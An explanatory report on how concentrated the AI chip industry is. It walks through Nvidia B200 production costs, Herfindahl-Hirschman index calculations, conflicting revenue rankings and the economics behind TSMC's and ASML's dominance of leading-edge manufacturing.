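# How concentrated the AI chip industry is, and what that means for its governance and resilience

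## How an AI chip is made and how concentration is measured

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same kind of work. Very few companies make these chips or the parts and equipment they require. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all AI chips at the leading edge, the newest generation of manufacturing technology in volume production. Three companies make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

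Competition authorities worry about concentrated markets because a dominant supplier may overcharge buyers or shut out rivals. Governments also worry that an earthquake or a war could halt a step that has only one supplier, and that a state with authority over that supplier can deny its products to other countries. Some people who want rules for AI see concentration as an opportunity, because a rule about chips would have to bind only a few companies. All of these arguments depend on knowing who carries out each production step and how to measure concentration.

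### From design files to a server rack

Nvidia's B200, part of the Blackwell generation launched in 2024, is a convenient example because Epoch AI has estimated what its main parts cost.

Nvidia's engineers start with a list of requirements, which they turn into a detailed model of the circuit's logic. They then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the logic into a physical layout. Nvidia pays for this software, and Synopsys and Cadence are two of the main sellers. A chip designer can also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as IP cores, from other vendors. Before manufacturing begins, the engineers simulate the chip and prove parts of its logic correct. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The manufacturer is involved from early on, because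 it supplies a process design kit with the information engineers need to design for one of its production processes. A company that moves a finished design to a different manufacturer therefore has to redo much of the work.

Nvidia sends the finished design files to TSMC and pays it to make the chips. The layout in the files goes onto photomasks, which work roughly like stencils. TSMC coats a 300-millimeter silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, develops the pattern and etches away the material left exposed. It repeats this with other masks, through hundreds of steps, until the transistors and the metal wiring above them are complete. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC buys from ASML, so Nvidia pays ASML only indirectly.

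A B200 contains two large dies (rectangles of silicon cut from a wafer), each about 800 square millimeters. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer made on the B200's process costs $17,000, and assumes that 40 to 70 percent of the dies work, most likely 60 percent. A wafer has room for a little over 60 whole dies of that size. If 60 percent work, it yields about 38 good dies at a cost of about $450 each, or $900 for the two in a B200.

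The memory costs far more than that. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with the dies stacked and wired together vertically through the silicon. It lets data reach the processor fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, sell it to Nvidia and ship it to TSMC. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes at an estimated $14 to $17 per gigabyte, or about $2,900.

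TSMC then joins the pieces. For most chips, a separate company cuts up the wafers, tests the dies and seals them in a protective case. AI accelerators need advanced packaging, which puts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this itself under the name CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Advanced packaging adds about $1,100 to the cost of a B200. The step is also risky because if a package fails its test, its good dies and all of its memory are lost. Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95 percent of packages pass.

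An Nvidia B200 costs around $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The processor dies, which most people would think of as "the chip", make up less than 15 percent of that. After dies, memory and packaging, the remaining cost is for auxiliary components and parts lost in failed packages. Across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52 percent of component spending at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025.

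Nvidia usually sells its AI chips as part of larger products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, priced a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, but later explained that prices would vary because the company would not be selling just the chip, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists its data center products as rack-scale systems, subsystems and modules; one liquid-cooled design connects 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 Nvidia central processors. Many of these products go to server makers such as Dell and Foxconn, which build them into complete machines for cloud companies and other data center owners. The cloud company therefore pays the server maker, the server maker pays Nvidia, Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers, and they pay the equipment makers. The cloud company also pays for networking, cooling and the building itself, and the $6,400 does not include those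 costs.

### Fabless companies, foundries and integrated manufacturers

Nvidia is a fabless company, meaning it designs and sells chips but owns no factory ("fab") to make them. TSMC is a foundry, a firm that makes chips that other firms design. Intel has traditionally both designed its processors and made them in its own factories, so it is known as an integrated device manufacturer (IDM). The three memory makers are also IDMs. Google fits these categories less neatly because it designs its TPUs mainly for its own data centers, which makes it both a chip designer and its own largest customer.

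Because different companies handle different steps of chip production, it makes more sense to measure concentration at each step than across the chip industry as a whole. TSMC's revenue from a B200 is part of Nvidia's cost, so adding the two companies' sales together counts the same silicon twice. It also treats a supplier and its customer as competitors.

### The two measures

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest firms. If the top three sellers in a market have 95 percent of sales, the three-firm share is 95 percent. This measure doesn't show how the three divide that 95 percent.

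The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does contain it. To calculate the index, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

One firm with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000. A market with very many small firms comes out near zero.

Suppose four firms sell a component, with shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 225 + 25 = 3,650. If the shares were instead 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent, the top three firms would still hold 95 percent of the market, but the index would double to 7,300.

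Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, which is easier to picture. Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), which calculates the HHI for many of the steps behind AI, credits this reading to the economist Morris Adelman in 1969. The market with the 50 percent leader is about as concentrated as one with 2.7 equal firms, and the market with the 85 percent leader as one with 1.4.

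Market share data usually end in a line marked "others". Akimitsu counts those firms in the market total but leaves their squared shares out of the index, so the published index is a lower bound. The error is small when the leading firms hold most of the market. Leaving out a 5 percent remainder lowers the index by at most 25 points.

The usual standard comes from American merger law, in the Merger Guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. *Guideline 1* defines a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market split equally among five firms (2,000) is above that threshold, and one split among six (1,667) is below it. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut the presumption. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice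 the product of their shares. If the 15 percent and 5 percent firms in the invented market merged, the index would rise by 2 × 15 × 5 = 150, to 3,800, and the agencies would presume the merger unlawful.

The threshold for a highly concentrated market was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when the agencies raised it to 2,500. The 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced in February 2025 that they remained in effect under the new administration. However, the guidelines apply to mergers. A company that reaches 90 percent of a market through its own growth does not break any rule by doing so, and an index of 8,000 is not in itself evidence of an offense.

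### Why a high index does not prove market power

Economists define market power as a firm's ability to influence the price it sells at and, in practice, to keep that price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The HHI is calculated from market shares and doesn't include prices or costs. People use it because shares are easier to find than costs.

The Cournot model, a standard theory in which firms sell identical goods and compete by choosing how much to produce, links concentration to profit margins. In *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, Syverson (2019) shows that the average margin in this model, as a fraction of the price, equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. If it stays the same, doubling the HHI doubles the margin. With an HHI of 3,650, or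 0.365 on this scale, and an elasticity of 2, the average margin is 0.365 / 2, or about 18 percent of the price.

But Syverson also describes a model, from the economists Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano, in which tougher competition raises concentration. Firms in the model have different costs and sell somewhat different products. If buyers become more willing to switch between products, competition gets tougher. High-cost firms lose sales fastest and some drop out, so low-cost firms end up with more of the market. Margins fall, and customers are better off. Market shares are a result of competition, so from the shares alone one "cannot even generally know which way the barometer is oriented".

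Shapiro (2019), in *Protecting Competition in the American Economy*, raises a similar concern about efficient firms that win share by being better, and another about how the market is defined. The second concern applies to accelerators. If buyers purchase 100 of them on the open market, 85 from one company and 15 from another, the leader has 85 percent and the index is 7,450. If a cloud company also builds 40 for its own use and those are counted, the leader's share falls to 61 percent and the index to about 4,620, even though the leader sells just as many chips. IAPS's estimate of Nvidia's share, 80 to 95 percent, excludes Google's TPUs because Google rents them out and does not sell them. Whether that is right depends on the question. A start-up that needs to buy chips cannot buy those TPUs, but it may be able to rent them, and a large cloud company can decide to design its own.

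Akimitsu replies that most of this debate is about markets defined too broadly, and that a single production step with no ready substitute is a correctly defined market. This argument is convincing for EUV machines but weaker for accelerators, for the reason just given. It also doesn't explain why the leading firm is ahead.

*Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton, 2019) argues that economists have to study markups industry by industry, estimating demand, marginal cost and fixed cost in each. Its review found industries where mergers had raised prices, and others where firms had taken on higher fixed costs to lower the cost of each unit. A company with high fixed costs needs a price well above marginal cost just to break even, and chip design has high fixed costs. Epoch AI's production cost for the B200 implies a gross margin of about 80 percent and a price of about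 $32,000, but that cost excludes the research behind the chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the company's spending on its modern GPU designs at more than $10 billion. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units in Epoch AI's model, $10 billion comes to a little over $2,000 each, less than a tenth of the gap between production cost and price. Software and other research would add to that figure. The margin is better evidence of pricing power than any market share, but it does not show whether Nvidia earned that power with a better product or protects it by unfair means.

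Much of this is irrelevant to the security of supply, because buyers depend on a sole supplier even when its price is modest. Akimitsu uses cost shares to distinguish the effect of a price rise from that of a lost supply. A price rise passes through to the final product in proportion to the input's share of the cost. Memory is about 45 percent of the cost of a B200, so if its price doubled, the chip would cost about 45 percent more to make. Doubling the price of an input that is a tiny part of the cost would hardly change the total, but production would stop if the input stopped arriving.

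### Counting computing capacity

A company's share also depends on whether we count chips or computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped, but over 66 percent of AI computing capacity. Counting chips understates Nvidia's position because its chips are faster on average.

The common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's 2022 chip. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's maximum rated number of 8-bit arithmetic operations per second by the H100's. A chip rated at twice the H100's speed counts as two H100-equivalents, and a B200 counts as somewhat more than two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

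A chip's measured computing power depends on the number format used. As a rough rule, a chip does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, but only if its designers built in support for the shorter format. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that if no American chips went to China, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026, depending on whether Blackwell chips were rated at 8-bit or 4-bit speed. One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, as Epoch AI does when it compares chips by price. A chip that does 1,000 operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 2,000 on 4-bit numbers then scores 8,000 either way.

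That fixes the format problem but leaves a larger one, because both units measure only rated arithmetic speed. They leave out memory, which is the most expensive part of the chip and often determines how fast a model runs. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity. Some analysts also adjust for memory. IFP, for example, compared the cost of two Nvidia chips at equal processing speed and equal memory bandwidth.

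Software is harder to quantify. A chip gets near its rated speed only when its software keeps the arithmetic units busy, so two chips with the same rating can take quite different amounts of time to do the same job. Nvidia says more than half of its engineers work on software, but measuring chips in H100-equivalents doesn't account for that work.

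## Who sells the most chips, from Intel's long lead to Nvidia's

In the second half of the 1980s, Japanese companies sold the most chips. NEC led, with Toshiba and Hitachi close behind, and all three were large memory makers. Intel took first place in 1992 thanks to its personal computer processors and kept it for 25 years. Then memory prices soared, and Samsung, the largest memory maker, passed Intel in 2017. The two companies traded places for several years after that, mostly because memory prices kept rising and falling. Gartner's (2024) annual ranking put Intel back in first place for 2023, when memory makers had one of their worst years ever. From 2023 to 2024, Intel's chip revenue barely moved, from $49 billion to $50 billion, while Samsung's rose from $41 billion to $66 billion.

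Nvidia ranked third in chip sales in 2023 and first in 2024. Gartner's preliminary results for 2024, published in February 2025, put Samsung first and Nvidia third, at $46 billion (Gartner, 2025). Its final results two months later put Nvidia first, at $76.7 billion (Gartner, 2025). Clarke's *Gartner upgrades Nvidia, drops Infineon* points out that Gartner also raised its estimate of Nvidia's chip sales for 2023. Nvidia's results for that year had been public for a year by then, so Gartner had probably changed how much of Nvidia's business it counts as chips. Other research firms' figures for 2024 were even higher, at $97.4 billion from Omdia and $115.6 billion in TechInsights' *McClean Report March 2025* (2025).

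### The 2025 ranking and why the rankings disagree

Gartner and Omdia agree on the top five companies of 2025, but not on how much they sold. The table compares preliminary figures from Gartner (2026) with Omdia's, which the electronics trade publication Evertiq (2026) reported in October.

| Company | Gartner, $ billion | Omdia, $ billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 125.7 | 150.3 | 24.6 |
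| Samsung | 72.5 | 85.8 | 13.3 |
| SK Hynix | 60.6 | 67.2 | 6.6 |
| Intel | 47.9 | 48.5 | 0.6 |
| Micron | 41.5 | 45.6 | 4.1 |
| Qualcomm | 37.0 | 38.9 | 1.9 |
| Broadcom | 34.3 | 39.5 | 5.2 |
| AMD | 32.5 | 32.7 | 0.2 |
| Apple | 24.6 | 34.4 | 9.8 |
| MediaTek | 18.5 | 19.1 | 0.6 |
| All others | 298.3 | about 269 | about −29 |
| Whole market | 793.4 | about 831 | about 38 |

Omdia and Gartner are within $1 billion of each other on Intel, AMD and MediaTek, but almost $25 billion apart on Nvidia. Neither set of figures comes with a definition of chip revenue, but Nvidia's own results show that both leave out much of its revenue. *Semiconductors Still Strong in 2025* (Jewell, 2025) reports that Nvidia forecast revenue of $45 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2025. The growth rate in TMTPost's *全球半导体TOP10，Q3纷争开始*, a Chinese review of the industry's latest results, implies revenue of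 about $57 billion in the next quarter. At that pace, Nvidia takes in a little over $200 billion a year. Omdia therefore counted roughly three quarters of Nvidia's revenue as chips, and Gartner a little over 60 percent.

The rest is probably equipment. Nvidia sells whole racks, which contain circuit boards, cables and cooling parts as well as chips, so an analyst has to decide how much of a rack's price to count as chip sales. An analyst might also subtract the high-bandwidth memory, since SK Hynix or Micron has already counted it in its own sales. But memory is about a tenth of the price of a B200, so subtracting it would explain only a small part of the gap.

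Apple is hard to rank because it designs chips for its own phones and computers and doesn't sell them separately, so there is no chip revenue to look up. Omdia's estimate of these chips' value is $10 billion higher than Gartner's. Jewell's firm, Semiconductor Intelligence, excludes Apple because it ranks only companies that sell chips on the open market. It also uses total company revenue in most cases, so its figure for Nvidia includes revenue from the racks.

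Some of the difference is due to timing. Gartner published its figures in January 2026, before the memory makers had reported a very strong fourth quarter. By August, Gartner (2026) had raised its total for 2025 to $809 billion. Chip companies report their shipments to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), and WSTS (2026) puts the total at $796 billion.

TSMC is missing from all of these rankings, although its revenue of about $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025 would have placed it second. That was about 50% more than Samsung's average quarterly revenue that year, by Omdia's figures. The rankings leave out foundries to avoid double counting, because a foundry's customers are the other companies on the list. DRAMeXchange, a service of the research firm TrendForce, ranks foundries separately and had TSMC first in the second quarter of 2026 with nearly $40.2 billion. The rankings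 don't avoid double counting consistently, though, since memory that ends up inside an accelerator can still appear in two companies' revenue.

### Four companies pulled away from the rest

Omdia also found that total chip revenue rose by about 53 percent between 2023 and 2025. Revenue at the ten largest companies grew by about 90 percent, while revenue at all the others combined grew by about 8 percent.

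Gartner's tables give much the same result. Its top ten for 2025 had grown by 81 percent since 2023, and everyone else by 11 percent. Within the top ten, Nvidia and the three memory makers grew by 161 percent. The other six (Intel, Qualcomm, Broadcom, AMD, Apple and MediaTek) together grew by 23 percent, half as much as the whole market, and Intel shrank. On Omdia's figures, Nvidia and the memory makers increased their share of the industry's revenue from 24 percent to 42 percent in those two years.

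The 90 percent figure needs care for two reasons. Memory sales were at the bottom of a slump in 2023, the starting year, so some of the memory makers' growth is recovery. Also, a list of the ten largest companies at the end of a period tends to include those that grew fastest. Micron and MediaTek, for example, ranked twelfth and thirteenth in 2023. Neither reason explains Nvidia's growth. By Gartner's count, its chip revenue more than tripled from 2023, which was its best year up to then.

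### Samsung catches up in 2026

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Samsung's chip division took in 147.1 trillion won in the quarter that ended in September, or about $101 billion at 1,450 won to the dollar. That was 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue. In 2025, Samsung's chip revenue was a little under 60 percent of Nvidia's, according to both Gartner's and Omdia's figures.

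Samsung may be ahead. The $115.8 billion covers everything Nvidia sold, including racks. If Gartner and Omdia still counted the same fractions of it as in 2025, Nvidia's chip revenue would be roughly $70 billion or $85 billion, and Samsung's would be higher. But Samsung's chip division also includes a foundry business, which the rankings would have to exclude. Without knowing how much revenue that business had, it's hard to say which company would come first.

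The other results TMTPost compiled show how far the ranking has shifted. SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won, or about $72 billion at the same exchange rate, and Micron had $54.2 billion in its latest fiscal quarter. Intel, which was first as recently as 2023, had about $16.5 billion. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, had 118.7 billion yuan, or $17 billion at seven yuan to the dollar, slightly more than Intel.

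Totals for the whole market are less certain than they look, and one widely repeated number is wrong. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reported third-quarter sales of $517.7 billion, up 24.1 percent from the second quarter. The figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade group that publishes WSTS's data. The total and growth rate imply second-quarter sales of about $417 billion, but in August ifeng's *全球芯片TOP 20最新榜单出炉* (2026) had put them at $368 billion, citing WSTS.

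The $368 billion figure can't be right. The same article reports that sales grew 35 percent from the first quarter to the second, and WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the two quarters together at $702 billion. With that total, a second quarter of $368 billion would mean growth of only 10 percent, from $334 billion, while $403 billion would mean growth of 35 percent, from $299 billion. SIA did announce $403.3 billion, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales hit $403 billion in Q2* (2026). That differs by about $14 billion, or 3 percent, from the figure implied by SIA's third-quarter report, most likely because WSTS revised the second quarter as companies corrected their data. Omdia's own total for that quarter is $425 billion, according to Chen's *Global semiconductor revenue hits record US$425B in 2Q26* (2026).

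### How much of the growth is price

Quarterly chip sales rose from $180 billion to more than $400 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but the industry is not making twice as many chips. SEMI, a trade association for chip manufacturing suppliers, reported that the total area of silicon wafers shipped rose 7.4 percent over the same period. Revenue per unit of silicon area therefore more than doubled.

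Wafer area is a rough measure of volume. A newer process fits more memory or transistors into the same area, and a square centimeter of an AI accelerator sells for far more than one of a cheap sensor. So a change in which chips are sold can raise revenue even if no price changes. But it would be surprising if that doubled the figure in a year, and the memory makers' profits suggest it didn't. SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, and Micron's gross margin was 86.8 percent. Margins that high mean prices are several times the cost of production.

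Gartner's August forecast separates memory from everything else:

| | 2025, $ billion | 2026 forecast, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 220 | 837 | 280% |
| All other chips | 589 | 718 | 22% |
| Total | 809 | 1,555 | 92% |

Memory accounts for more than four fifths of the increase. The forecasts have gone up since then. On December 1, EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reported that WSTS now expects memory sales to rise 345 percent this year. AI data centers need more memory than manufacturers can supply, and buyers are bidding up the price.

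Samsung's rise in 2026 is partly due to the memory cycle, which also put it ahead of Intel in 2017 and behind again in 2019. If memory prices fall, Samsung could lose much of this revenue even if it makes as many chips as before. Nvidia's position depends much less on the memory cycle, and a drop in memory prices would lower its costs.

### The concentration index for the industry and for its parts

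The HHI for the whole industry is low. With Omdia's shares for 2025, the calculation is:

18.1² + 10.3² + 8.1² + 5.8² + 5.5² + 4.8² + 4.7² + 4.1² + 3.9² + 2.3² ≈ 650

Nvidia contributes half of that. The sum leaves out companies outside the top ten, but none of them has a larger share than MediaTek's 2.3 percent, so together they could add at most 75 points. A market of about 15 equal-sized firms would also have an index of 650, which is far below the merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800. Using Gartner's smaller estimate for Nvidia lowers the index to about 525. The same ten companies would have scored about 290 on Gartner's revenue figures for 2023, so concentration has risen quickly from a low base.

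The index has kept rising in 2026. Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron alone would give an index of roughly 900 to 1,200 for the third quarter, depending on how much of Nvidia's revenue counts as chips. This is a crude estimate, since the companies' quarters don't line up and Samsung's foundry sales are included. But it illustrates a weakness of basing the index on revenue. Higher memory prices were enough to raise it, without any large competitor leaving the market or merging with another.

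For AI accelerators the index is several times higher. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had over 66 percent of the computing capacity shipped by late 2025, counting only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's share contributes 66² = 4,356 points. The other four companies add between 289 points, if they split the remaining 34 percent equally, and almost 1,156, if one of them had nearly all of it. The index is therefore between about 4,650 and 5,500.

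These capacity figures are estimates, and Epoch AI gives most of its numbers a 90 percent confidence interval with an upper bound about twice the lower bound. It is most confident about Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least confident about Amazon. It also leaves out smaller designers, which makes the five look slightly more dominant than they are. The index is still unlikely to be near 1,800, because even a 55 percent share for Nvidia would alone contribute 3,025 points.

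The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. By number of chips, Nvidia had only about half, which gives an index of at least 3,100. Akimitsu cites analysts' estimates that one firm supplies 86 percent of accelerators, and that firm alone would add about 7,400 (86²) to the index. Such estimates usually measure revenue, which makes Nvidia's share larger. Nvidia charges its customers several times what a chip costs to make, whereas Google has mostly bought its TPUs for its own use, at the price its suppliers charge.

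The next table puts these results beside the indices that Akimitsu calculated for other steps, using market data for 2025.

| Market | Largest shares | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, by revenue | Nvidia 18% | about 650 | 15 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three 63% | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip design software | top three 74% | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
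| AI accelerators, by capacity | Nvidia 66% | 4,650 to 5,500 | about 2 |
| AI accelerators, analysts' share | Nvidia 86% | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

The chip industry is either quite competitive or close to a monopoly, depending on the row. The index in the first row is low because it combines companies that mostly do not compete with each other. Someone who needs to train an AI model can't do it with MediaTek's phone processors, or with DRAM alone. A concentration index is informative only if buyers in the market could switch between its sellers.

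Lithography is a good example. ASML is one of five companies that together have 70 percent of sales of all chip factory equipment. If the five were equal in size, they would contribute only 980 points to the index. But a factory that needs an EUV machine can't use another supplier's etching machine instead, so the relevant index for that factory is 10,000. The packaging figure is more debatable because CoWoS is TSMC's own name for its process, and a wider market that included other companies' ways of joining processors to memory would have a lower index.

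The choice of market could decide a merger case. Suppose SK Hynix wanted to buy Micron. They have 8.1 and 5.5 percent of revenue in the chip industry as a whole, so the merger would raise the index by 2 × 8.1 × 5.5 = 89 points, to about 735. Both the increase and the resulting index are below the thresholds in the merger guidelines, so the agencies would have no reason to presume harm. In high-bandwidth memory, where Akimitsu's index is consistent with shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent, the same merger would reduce the number of suppliers from three to two and raise the index by about 2,400 points, far above the guidelines' threshold of 100.

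## TSMC and ASML: why leading-edge manufacturing has so few suppliers

TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Both companies bought one or two rivals around 2000, but they gained most of their share by growing while other companies stopped competing.

### A factory for other companies' designs

Until the 1980s, nearly every company that sold chips also made them. Design and manufacturing began to separate after Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), which taught engineers to design chips using simplified layout rules, without knowing a particular factory's details. New companies could then sell chips without owning a plant. They rented spare capacity from integrated manufacturers, which put their own products first when demand was strong and could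 study their customers' designs.

Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips for other companies and sell none of its own. The Taiwanese government put up about half of the capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips provided a little over a quarter, along with manufacturing technology. TSMC started a couple of generations behind the leaders, and much of its early work was filling orders that integrated manufacturers didn't want to fill themselves. Fabless companies became its main customers as their number grew.

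A chip designer takes a risk when it sends its files to a manufacturer, which sees the whole layout and learns about the product long before competitors do. In a shortage, the manufacturer also decides whose wafers to run. Apple's experience with Samsung shows why a designer might prefer a supplier with no products of its own. Samsung made the processors for the early iPhones while its phone division was becoming Apple's biggest competitor, and in 2011 Apple sued it for copying the iPhone. Apple began moving its processors to TSMC in 2014, and by the 2016 iPhone TSMC was making all of them.

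TSMC still has to protect each customer's secrets from competitors, as with Nvidia and AMD, and divide its capacity between them. But it has no chip of its own to favor. This neutrality helps explain why foundries did better than integrated manufacturers with spare capacity, but not why TSMC did so much better than other foundries. UMC and GlobalFoundries were just as neutral, and both stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018.

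### The cost of an empty factory

Suppose a leading-edge factory costs $20 billion, which its owner writes off at $4 billion a year for five years. The cost per wafer then depends on how many wafers the factory processes. In the table, the $4,000 for materials, energy and staff is invented, and the $18,500 price is Epoch AI's middle estimate for a wafer from TSMC's 4-nanometer process.

| | Full factory | Underused factory |
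|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 600,000 | 240,000 |
| Factory cost per wafer | $6,700 | $16,700 |
| Other costs per wafer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost per wafer | $10,700 | $20,700 |
| Result at $18,500 per wafer | $4.7 billion profit per year | $0.5 billion loss per year |

Over five years, the full factory earns more than $23 billion, enough to pay for another one. Its owner could also cut the price to $12,000 and still make money, while the underused factory would lose about $2 billion a year at that price.

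The owner of the underused factory would still keep it open, because the $20 billion is already spent and any price above $4,000 covers the cost of running the plant. But the owner has no reason to build another factory for the next generation. GlobalFoundries left the leading edge in roughly this way. In August 2018 it abandoned its 7-nanometer process after buying EUV machines, and it still makes chips on older processes.

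A company with fewer orders could narrow the gap by building a smaller factory. But there is a limit to how small the factory can economically be, because a production line needs many kinds of expensive machine and wastes money if any of them stand idle.

The leader's advantage continues after the five-year write-off period ends. TSMC's 5-nanometer process went into volume production in 2020, so the earliest equipment for it is now fully written off. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October call with investors, that the process still brought in 28 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometer equipment in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips. A newcomer selling the same kind of wafer would have to charge enough to cover the cost of new machines.

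### Research and experience

Research costs the same however many wafers a company sells. TSMC's operating expenses, which are mostly research, came to 7.8 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $3.6 billion. A foundry with a tenth of the revenue would have to spend 78 percent of its revenue to match that amount.

Manufacturers also get better with practice. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much better, using quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Companies don't publish the cost of each chip, so the two economists inferred costs from prices and market shares. They found that cost fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience:

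cost = a × E^(−0.32)

E is the company's experience, measured in units produced, and a is a constant. Doubling E multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.8.

Companies also learned from each other, gaining about a third as much from a unit a rival produced as from one of their own. After one year, the full factory in the table would therefore have the equivalent of 600,000 + 240,000/3 = 680,000 wafers of experience, and the underused one 240,000 + 600,000/3 = 440,000. The full factory's costs would be about 13 percent lower, compared with 25 percent if companies learned nothing from rivals.

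Irwin and Klenow also found that experience carried over from one generation of DRAM to the next in only two of the seven cases. Old data on memory chips is only a rough guide to processors, but if processors are similar, learning rewards the company that produces the most in each generation and can't explain why TSMC has led several generations in a row. Yield clearly has a large effect on the cost of very large chips. Raising the B200's yield from 40 to 70 percent, the bottom and top of Epoch AI's range, would cut the cost of a working die by 43 percent.

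### Why a bigger market has not attracted more manufacturers

One might expect a market growing this fast to make room for more companies. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains when it does and when it doesn't. In the simplest version of the Cournot model, n identical companies share a market with total sales S, and each earns S/n² before paying its entry cost F. Companies keep entering until another one could no longer cover F, which gives:

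n = √(S/F)

A market with $90 billion in sales and an entry cost of $10 billion has room for three companies. If sales quadruple to $360 billion and the entry cost stays the same, it has room for six. But a bigger market also gives companies a reason to compete by spending more on a better product. If that competition raises the entry cost to $40 billion, the market still has room for only three.

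Sutton tested the theory on food and drink industries in six countries, where advertising was the spending that grew with the market. A later book extended the theory to research spending.

TSMC's capital spending has grown almost as fast as its revenue. In 2019, it had revenue of $34.6 billion and capital spending of $14.9 billion. For 2026, its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $175 billion, five times as much. It plans capital spending of $60 to $64 billion that year, up from the $52 to $56 billion it planned in January and about four times the 2019 figure. If a rival's entry cost has risen in proportion, Sutton's formula leaves room for hardly any more companies than before. But some of this money only buys more factories of the same kind, which a larger market would need anyway. Research and more expensive machines are closer to the costs Sutton had in mind.

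TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction. It usually builds four or five at a time, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

Customers' own investments also protect the leader. Chip designers start work on a process years before production and license circuit blocks that fit only that process. TSMC plans to start volume production on its A14 process in 2028, and more customers are helping to develop it than were involved with the 2-nanometer process at the same stage. A customer that moved to another foundry would have to repeat that work and risk a product on a process with unproven yields. The other foundry would therefore have to offer a discount while its factory was still mostly empty.

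### Who is left at each generation

The number of companies making the most advanced processors has fallen from more than twenty to three. The rows below are approximate because generation names no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of a transistor, and companies use them differently.

| Process generation | Volume production from | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | about 2001 | more than 20 |
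| 16/14 nm | 2014 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC |
| 7 nm | 2018 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC |
| 5 and 3 nm | 2020 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 2 nm | 2025 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |

SMIC, China's largest foundry, reached 7 nanometers without EUV machines and has since gone somewhat further. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy government funding, plans to start 2-nanometer production in 2027.

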